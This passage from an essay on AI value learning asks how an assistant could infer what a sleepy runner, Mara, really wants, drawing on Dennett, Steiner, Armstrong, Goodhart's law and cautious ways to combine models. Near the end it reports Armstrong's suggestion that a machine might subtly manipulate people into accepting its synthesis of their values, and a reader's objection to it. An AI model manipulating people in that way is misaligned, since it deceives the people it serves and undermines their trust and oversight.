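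Something similar could happen with Mara. Suppose two observers predict 100 of her choices between effort and comfort. One thinks she wants to be fit but sometimes weakens, and the other thinks she wants an easy life but sometimes feels guilty. They agree on 80 of the choices and get 70 of those right. They disagree on the other 20, and each gets 10 right. Both are right on 80 per cent of the choices, and an assistant would have no reason to trust one over the other on the 20 where they disagree.

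An observer who used both accounts could predict better than one who used either alone, with 87.5 per cent confidence when the accounts agree and 50 per cent when they disagree. With the best code, recording the 100 choices would take about 63 bits instead of 72. Over a long enough record, this saving would exceed the extra bits needed to describe a second account, so the combination would be the more compact pattern. But it would treat the disputed choices as equally likely to go either way, so the assistant couldn't learn from it what Mara wants.

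In one sense, the best pattern for prediction is unique. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* mentions a proof of this that Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield published in 2001. We can group a process's possible histories by the probabilities they give for everything that could happen next. Apart from negligible exceptions, this is the only way to predict as well as possible while storing as little information as possible. Shalizi declined to say what this implies for Quine's or Dennett's views. The proof probably doesn't help determine what a person values, because the best predictor of Mara's mornings is the same whether λ is 1 or −1.

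*Really Real Patterns* (2022) argues that Dennett left it unclear how far he was a realist, and proposes a more firmly realist test. Under this test, a system clearly has a pattern if a short program can interpret the system's physical states as that pattern. This would rule out accounts of Mara that need a long and contrived interpretation. It might not rule out a good account after every want in it is reversed, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the reversal adds little to a program's length.

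### Wanting something already

In another reply to Steiner, a reader argued that anyone who builds an AI to get something wants that thing, and is an agent at least in that respect. The reader illustrated this with a dialogue. A says that people don't want things, and that it would be bad to build an AI that assumes they do. B asks what "bad" means. A says it means not leading to what people want, and has no answer when B asks what "want" means.

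Steiner replied that when he called an outcome bad, he meant bad by his wants in the ordinary sense, according to the model he had of himself at the time. B might say that the AI should find that model and use it, but Steiner said that he uses several models of himself, all vague and fallible. Saying that he wants whatever he ends up choosing would give no guidance to someone who hasn't chosen yet.

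The reader more or less accepted this but thought some of the variation was manageable. If wants change over time, the machine can use the present ones. If people have several models of themselves, their brains must weigh these models somehow, and researchers could study how.

The reader's original argument shows that people have wants, which Steiner had not denied, but not that there is only one correct account of them. Similarly, two friends who agree to meet in town assume that the town exists, but not that it has an exact edge. Going by present wants also doesn't help an assistant decide at ten at night whether to wake Mara at six, because what she wants at ten conflicts with what she wants at six.

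### Looking in the brain

If people have wants, neuroscientists may be able to find them. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) treats what kind of computation values are, how they form and how the brain uses them to guide action as scientific questions. It takes the existence of human values as obvious because they guide what people do. But their existence wouldn't establish that only one description of them is correct. According to Dennett, the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them, like sentences in an inner language. Dennett replied that many small processes could together produce the order in people's behaviour even if no single process contains it, just as birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics although those principles aren't written anywhere in the bird.

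Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, looked for something in nature that matches what we call values, preferences or taste. The only candidate Worley found was valence, which is roughly how good or bad something feels. On this view, valence largely explains how people decide, and preferences are just statistical regularities in their decisions. Worley thinks the decisions come first, because animals make decisions without knowing their preferences. But Worley admits that valence doesn't fully explain ideals or meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone on hunger strike may feel terrible and still think she is doing what she values most.

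In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, John Wentworth and David Lorell start instead from the brain's reward signals, which they think the brain treats as evidence about what the person values. Suppose someone tries escamoles and enjoys them, then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. On reflection, she realises she has an automatic aversion to eating insects. That aversion would cause disgust whatever she valued, so the disgust is only weak evidence that she doesn't value escamoles.

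Wentworth and Lorell compare a person's values to an object that exists only in a computer-generated video. Nobody can touch it, but viewers can discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will still be there later. The object is "a thing" to the extent that treating the images as views of one object makes them easier to compress. Similarly, values are "a thing" to the extent that one consistent valuation compresses the person's reward signals. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the signals may not compress well, in which case a sceptic about values would be right.

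This is close to Dennett's test and has similar difficulties. Readers raised the case of rats that dislike very salty water but seek it out when they are short of salt. This could mean that their values change, or that they value a stable salt balance all along. The reply was that the better account is the one that compresses the rewards more, which is reasonable when one account clearly does.

It is harder to tell what a person values when drugs are involved. Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to half of a television screen turning blue. Viewers would conclude that the television was faulty, not that half the object on screen had become a blue square. But one reader pointed out that some people say they love a drug and don't regard its effects as a fault. Another argued that if there is no real object behind the images, nothing determines whether the blue is a fault or part of the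 show. Some people would be horrified to spend their lives in a machine that simulated happiness, while others would accept if they could forget they were in it. The two groups may have similar reward signals but disagree about which to trust.

Wentworth accepted that data may be unable to settle such a disagreement, but thought this was normal. Even someone who knew the speed of every particle in a gas would be slightly uncertain about its temperature, because temperature is a quantity in a model and the speeds are only evidence about it. But that uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the number of particles grows. The relative error in an estimate from N particles is about √(2/(3N)), which is 8 per cent for 100 particles and about five parts in a trillion for a litre of air. More reward signals, by contrast, wouldn't resolve the dispute about the drug if both accounts explain every signal.

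Looking at reward signals is also a theoretical choice. Wentworth and Lorell distinguish a person's values from what she says she wants, what she chooses and how good she feels at the moment. A scientist could record Mara's statements, choices, feelings and reward signals at six in the morning and find that they suggest different values. A better scanner would make the recordings more accurate but would not show which of them to count as her values.

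### What Mara knows about herself

Mara may know things that an observer doesn't, such as whether the thought of running fills her with dread or merely bores her. One reader thought the thermostat comparison ignored this, and argued that because people can introspect on their desires, a good model of those desires must include that ability. Steiner mostly agreed, but he thought introspection is better at producing statements than at assigning a value to every state of the world. He also pointed out that no separate part of the brain does the introspecting, so deciding which mental processes count as introspection is another choice about how to describe a person.

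People can be wrong about what they value, and this may be better evidence that there is a fact about it. For example, someone might say she thought she wanted to be a lawyer until she tried it. Wentworth and Lorell argue that remarks like this show that the brain reasons as if there were real values to learn about. One reader replied that a person who tries something and is disappointed has learned about the thing, not about her values.

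Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that reasoning as if there were real values doesn't guarantee that there are any. They illustrate this with a program that operates on the firm assumption that it is in the Game of Life but gets its data from a webcam. The program would carefully estimate the positions of moving shapes on a grid that didn't exist.

Introspection can still rule out many accounts of what a person values. If Mara sincerely says at ten at night that she would love to be a runner, it is hard to believe she has no interest in running. But at six she may say just as sincerely that she wants to be left alone. An observer who trusts introspection then has to reconcile the two reports.

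### The comparison with measurement

A measurement that depends on a theory can still be objective if instruments that rely on different theories give the same result. If a mercury thermometer, an electrical one and an infrared one all read 39 degrees, an error in one of the theories is unlikely to explain the agreement.

Agreement of this kind also helps with a problem the philosopher James McAllister has raised about science in general. Data contain many patterns, and we need some way to tell which are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. A pattern that appears under only one set of assumptions is a poor candidate for such evidence.

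By this standard, some claims about values are well supported. We can watch how Mara crosses the road, ask her about it, measure her fear when a lorry comes close, or reason from what nearly everyone wants. All these methods imply that she doesn't want a lorry to hit her, wherever we draw her boundary. But different methods give different answers about running. Her choices on mornings without the lock suggest that she prefers to stay in bed, her alarm suggests that she wants to run, and the correction for present bias assumes that she has a bias. Steiner's argument therefore fails as a general proof that there are no facts about what people value, but it may well be right about Mara and running.

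Even the agreement between methods about the lorry depends on the shared assumption that people tend to pursue what they want. An observer who assumed throughout that people tend to avoid what they want would find just as much agreement, so that account must be unbelievable for some other reason.

### Reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the search for preferences for a different reason. A preference ranks options without including the reasons for the ranking. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons, using concepts such as health, beauty and honesty that both describe a thing and evaluate it. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each concept separately, combines these evaluations into a ranking as far as possible, and then decides what to do.

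A person's ranking may have gaps, where she has no settled way to compare two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not think they are equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, so one option must rank higher or the two must tie. A model that allows gaps could record that Mara has no settled ranking of health against rest, instead of assigning her one.

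Knowing why Mara runs would also help an assistant in new situations. If she runs for her health, she might like an exercise bike, but if she runs to be alone outdoors, she probably wouldn't.

But looking for reasons doesn't remove the dependence on theory. When Mara stays in bed, she may not think running is healthy, she may care more about rest than health, or she may rank running higher and fail to act on it. Her 4 runs in 20 mornings fit all three explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may reveal too little about the concepts people use. They suggest drawing on language models, which have learned from human writing how people use words such as "healthy". This is useful evidence, because what a word means is more public than what a person wants. Still, people disagree about what is healthy, and an assistant would have to decide whether to use Mara's idea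 of health, her doctor's or the most common one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, for example by acting out of habit to save the effort of planning. They think this assumption may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which a preference for simplicity doesn't, because it favours a Mara who pursues her wants imperfectly over one who pursues the opposite of what she wants. It appeals to them partly because it is a way of trying to make sense of people as rational creatures. That reason is normative, much like the one for charity, and someone who rejected it could know every fact about Mara's brain and still disagree with them about what she wants.

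## Deciding what to do when several models fit

An assistant has to either wake Mara or let her sleep, even if nobody can say which account of her is correct. Steiner doubts that any account is correct, but he thinks some are much better than others and proposed a way to score them.

### Competent preferences

Steiner calls a preference competent if treating someone as an agent who has it helps to predict what they do across many contexts. Suppose he says he prefers two bananas to one. The preference is competent if he reliably takes two when he can, at any time of day and however someone offers them. It isn't if his answer depends on the wording of the question or on which arguments about bananas he heard first, even if he is sincere.

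Steiner argued that competence doesn't depend on how often people get what they want. Someone who has only ever had one banana at a time can competently want two, if that helps to explain how they have reacted to getting one. This was his reply to the suggestion that it might be more accurate to say that such a person wants two bananas except when somebody gives them one.

Steiner suggested measuring competence as the number of bits a model saves in predicting the person, minus the number needed to describe the model. Recording whether Mara ran on each of her 30 mornings takes 30 bits. With a model that gives her a 90 per cent chance of running when the lock is on and a 20 per cent chance when it is off, the best code needs about 19. The model saves about 11 bits, so its score is positive if describing it takes fewer than that. Over 300 similar mornings it would save about 109. The score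 doesn't settle whether the lock is part of Mara, because both models of the lock make these predictions and are probably about equally long.

Steiner acknowledged limits to this idea. It applies only to models that describe a person as an agent, and he couldn't yet say exactly which models those are. Without a good definition, an account of Mara with all her wants reversed might score almost as well as a sensible one. The models also have to allow for human limitations. Steiner is physically able to take some series of actions that would cure cancer, but his failure to take them doesn't mean he wants people to have cancer. The score also doesn't measure how important a preference is, since people can be vague about what they care about most and perfectly consistent about trifles. But Steiner suspected that a preference can't matter very much to someone if it is useless for predicting what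 they do.

Competent preferences can also conflict. A wish for bacon and a wish to stay slim may both help predict the same person's behavior, and the score doesn't determine which of them an assistant should serve.

### Goodhart's law

Sometimes the choice between models is easy. Steiner gives the example of trainers who rewarded dolphins with a fish for each piece of rubbish they removed from their pool. The dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it up so they could deliver more pieces. Assuming that the trainers wanted a clean pool predicts their behavior far better than assuming they wanted one full of scraps, so we can safely say the scheme failed.

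The dolphins illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He originally wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The number of pieces delivered was a good guide to how clean the pool was until the trainers started rewarding the dolphins for pieces.

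Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when pursuing a stand-in for what we value makes things worse. In a simple example, only happiness x and beauty y matter, and the value of the world is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

In Neth's model, someone maximises happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure. If they start with 3 units of each, they end with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If they start with 2 units of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so a crude measure can still be better than none. The model comes from Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who proved that maximising a measure drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level if everything competes for the same resources.

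One remedy is to stop optimizing before results on the true objective start to get worse. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) suggested this for machine learning in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* and proposed a way to measure the effect. Neth thinks stopping early could work in public policy too, but only if people can tell when things are getting worse, which is difficult if what they care about is hard to measure or the harm takes years to appear.

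All these accounts compare a measure with what people really want. Steiner thinks that for human values in general there is nothing to compare the measure with, so he restates the law in terms of disagreement between models. Making the world extremely good according to one model of a person's values often makes it bad according to other reasonable models. Steiner considers this version an advantage because we can compare models with each other but can't look up a person's true values.

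The mathematics doesn't depend on which version we choose. If a person values only happiness under one reasonable model, and happiness and beauty equally under another, the same calculation shows that perfecting the world by the first model can make it worse by the second. But the usual version also assumes less than Steiner suggests, since Neth shows that it needs only a ranking of possible worlds, which may have gaps, and not a unique number for each. One of Steiner's readers defended the law as a warning about the best case, arguing that if maximising an estimate is dangerous even when there are true values to estimate, it is hardly safer when there are none.

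### Ten opinions of a meal

The domain of validity of a person's preferences is the range of situations in which reasonable models of those preferences still agree. Steiner compares it to the range of speeds at which Newton's physics works. A situation can fall outside this range even when two models always predict the same behaviour, because they can still disagree about what the person wants. The two models of Mara's lock predict the same behaviour every morning but disagree about whether an assistant would help her by disabling the lock, so disabling it is outside the domain. Pulling her out of the way of a lorry is inside the domain because both models agree that she would want it.

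Steiner's example of what can go wrong outside the domain is a machine that looks for the best possible meal using ten models of someone's taste. Nine of them give a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the last gives it 1,000 out of 10. The mean is

(9 × 2 + 1,000)/10 = 101.8.

A machine that ranks meals by their mean score will choose this meal over one that all ten models rate at 10. The median and the minimum are both 2, so a machine that uses either will prefer the other meal. Steiner also suggests penalising disagreement among the models. The standard deviation of the ten scores is 299.4, and subtracting a third of it from the mean also gives 2.

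These rules differ in other cases. If the last model had given the meal −1,000 because it predicted an allergic reaction, the median would still be 2, but the minimum would be −1,000. The minimum is therefore more cautious, but it also lets a single bad model rule out any meal.

A quantiliser is another cautious option. It chooses at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of ordinary plans instead of searching for the best plan. It is unlikely to pick a bizarre plan, but Steiner thinks it is too weak for problems that people find hard.

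### Does caution require that no model is true?

The mean is the right guide for some kinds of uncertainty. If exactly one of the ten models is correct, all ten are equally likely, and the scores measure what is really at stake, then the meal is like a lottery ticket with a one in ten chance of paying 1,000. Someone who accepted many such gambles would do much better on average than someone who refused them. Steiner agrees that this is how to handle uncertainty about a fact, but he thinks that no model of a person is the true one. On his view, the meal scores very well under one description of the person and poorly under the other nine, and the high score does not represent a one in ten chance of a great outcome.

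Caution can be defended without this argument. The scale only went up to 10, so a score of 1,000 is good evidence that the last model has broken down. If the machine caps that score at 10, the mean falls to 2.8. More generally, anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. This risk is greatest far from the data, because models that fit the same observations diverge there. Correcting for it favours familiar options, as Steiner remarked in reply to a reader.

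Abram Demski makes a similar case in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). Averaging is sure to be the best policy only if the machine's probabilities are good and the true utility function is among the candidates. Otherwise, a mixture of slightly wrong functions is just another slightly wrong function. Even if the true function is on the list, it may have no influence on the choice unless its probability is above one half, because an option that is terrible by the true function may be excellent by all the others. For example, a machine that gives equal probability to people wanting paperclips and people wanting staples may make only whichever takes fewer resources, rather than some of each. *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, also argues that averaging would be best for an agent with ideal beliefs, but that probably no real machine could have them. The actions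 that look best to a machine are usually ones it has little data about, so it has to rely on its initial assumptions.

Armstrong is more optimistic about averaging if the utility functions are realistic. He imagines a robot that gets a point for each turn it spends on the correct square. It assigns a 50.1 per cent probability to the left square being correct and 49.9 per cent to the right. It should go left and stay there forever, which seems to ignore nearly half of the possibilities. But if each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the robot should keep returning to both. Armstrong argues that we fear extreme outcomes largely because we know our own values have similar diminishing returns, so we would not accept a world with twice as much friendship and no fun.

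The difference between Steiner's view and the ordinary one appears only after all these corrections. Suppose the machine's probabilities are excellent and there is still a one in ten chance that the meal is worth 1,000. Someone who believes there is a fact about the person's taste should probably take the gamble, but Steiner need not. However, denying that any model is true isn't by itself a reason to prefer the minimum to the mean, since one could treat the mean as a fair compromise between ten acceptable descriptions, much as Pettigrew averages over a person's selves. Steiner is cautious because he has a preference about how his preferences are interpreted. He doesn't want a machine to act because one model of him implies that he would be ecstatic when other reasonable models are inconclusive.

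### Meta-preferences

Steiner proposes choosing among models in general by using a person's meta-preferences, which include their views about which of their wants are addictions or biases, how to settle conflicts between wants, and how much detail a model of them should include. For example, Steiner likes dancing and the taste of sugar, but finds it obvious that he shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home eating sugar. He also doesn't want a machine to model him in as much detail as possible, because it might then conclude that he wants whatever he does, or that he wants to obey the laws of physics.

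An assistant could describe two models to Mara. In the first, she is a runner who is weak in the mornings. In the second, she loves her bed and feels guilty about it. If she firmly prefers the first, Steiner would count that as a reason to use it, even though it predicts what she does in the mornings no better than the second. The assistant would learn how she wants it to see her, but not that the first model had been true all along.

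A machine has to infer meta-preferences from words and actions, as it does other preferences, and nobody has worked out how to do this well. Steiner thought that language models were good at stating meta-preferences, but that it was hard to change how they model a person by giving them a written description.

### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong has a more detailed plan to combine everything a person wants at a given time into one utility function. It starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their minds between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. The proof that behaviour doesn't determine preferences doesn't apply to these comparisons, because they are inside the brain. Armstrong accepts that treating them as what the person wants is still a normative assumption.

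The machine would estimate how the person would answer many brief hypothetical questions and weight each partial preference by its strength. It would then group similar preferences, extend them to situations the person has never considered, put them on a common scale and add them up. Meta-preferences would raise or lower the weights. Preferences about extreme situations would count for less, because the ideas people use to think about ordinary life may not work there.

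Armstrong worked through an early version in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), using the conflict between bacon and slimness. In essence, the weight of each reward R is

W(R) = max(0, Σ w(v) e(v, R)),

where w(v) is how strongly the person holds a value v, and e(v, R) is how far that value endorses the reward, with negative numbers for disapproval. Suppose someone holds "I want to keep slim" with a strength of 0.5 and "I'm not worried about my weight" with a strength of 0.8, and that these endorse slimness at 1 and −1. The sum is −0.3, so slimness gets a weight of 0. It doesn't get a negative weight, because not caring about being slim is different from wanting to be fat.

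Liposuction might let the person have both bacon and slimness, but they have never thought about it. They may reject it if they first hear of it as a way for lazy people to cheat, and accept it if they first hear of it as a way for efficient people to optimise. Armstrong's machine would average the opinions they might form without undue influence. But if they would end up either strongly opposed or indifferent, the average is a mild opposition that they would never feel.

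Armstrong and Steiner both think that a machine has to construct a person's values rather than discover them, and want it to avoid strange situations. They differ over what it should construct. Armstrong wants a utility function because he expects other kinds of preferences to be unstable in a machine that can modify itself. If preferences will settle into a stable form anyway, he would rather choose that form carefully than let them drift into it. Steiner prefers to keep many overlapping models and have the machine keep learning how to combine them. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), he compared Armstrong's plan to a blueprint for a dam by someone who doesn't yet know how water and concrete behave.

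A reader of Armstrong's plan doubted that a machine could extend partial preferences to every possible world. The reader valued pleasant conscious experiences, but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this, though he thought the difficult part was connecting the person's concepts to the world, not combining their preferences. Someone who has to use the finished utility function faces the same difficulty either way.

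### Circles and starting points

Both proposals are circular, because a machine can't learn how Mara wants it to interpret her without first interpreting something she says or does. Steiner accepts this in *Goodhart*, the last essay of his series. He thinks we should choose a model by learning how humans want to be modelled, not by applying principles that make no reference to humans. The circularity does little harm if the first model is good enough to understand corrections. But an assistant that began with λ = −1 would take Mara's objections to its model as a sign that she liked it.

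The result therefore depends on where the machine starts. Steiner thinks some such dependence is unavoidable, since someone has to tell the machine to begin with humans. Armstrong tries to limit it. The wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so a machine that acted on it by favouring simple wishes could give it more and more weight. He would prevent such loops by starting with a fixed method that meta-preferences can alter only in certain ways. A different fixed method would produce a different utility function, but he hopes any sensible one would avoid disasters, because nearly everyone has strong preferences against them. That hope is reasonable, but it doesn't help an assistant decide whether to wake Mara.

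Meta-preferences can also conflict. Suppose Mara holds two, each with a weight of 1, and each implies that the other should count for half as much. Armstrong's early method applies the first to the second, which gives weights of 1 and 0.5. It then reverses the order and averages the results, so each gets 0.75. This always produces an answer, but Mara may not recognise it as hers. She may even object to any answer, because people dislike being told what they really want. Armstrong suggested involving people in the process, and perhaps also having the machine subtly manipulate them into accepting a result known to be safe. A reader replied that anyone who found out about the manipulation would trust the machine less.

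In his comments on Armstrong's plan, Steiner wrote that people often describe how to reason about their values in ways that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. He thought a machine with a full model of the person would cope better than one that assembled separate answers. But his later proposal also relies on what people think about their preferences, so it needs a way to tell good meta-preferences from bad ones.

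A reader of *Goodhart* raised a more practical objection to the advice to stay within the domain of validity: sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want machines to invent new technologies. Steiner had already conceded that avoiding unfamiliar situations could be a serious drawback for anyone with ambitious plans.

Models can still agree in a new situation. If someone invents a painless cure for a disease that Mara has, every reasonable model of her will imply that she wants it. But the models would disagree about a pill that gave her all the health benefits of running. If she runs for her health, she should take the pill instead of running, but if she values the effort, she would lose something by doing so. Withholding the pill wouldn't keep her situation familiar for long, because once her friends were taking it, she might have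 nobody to run with.
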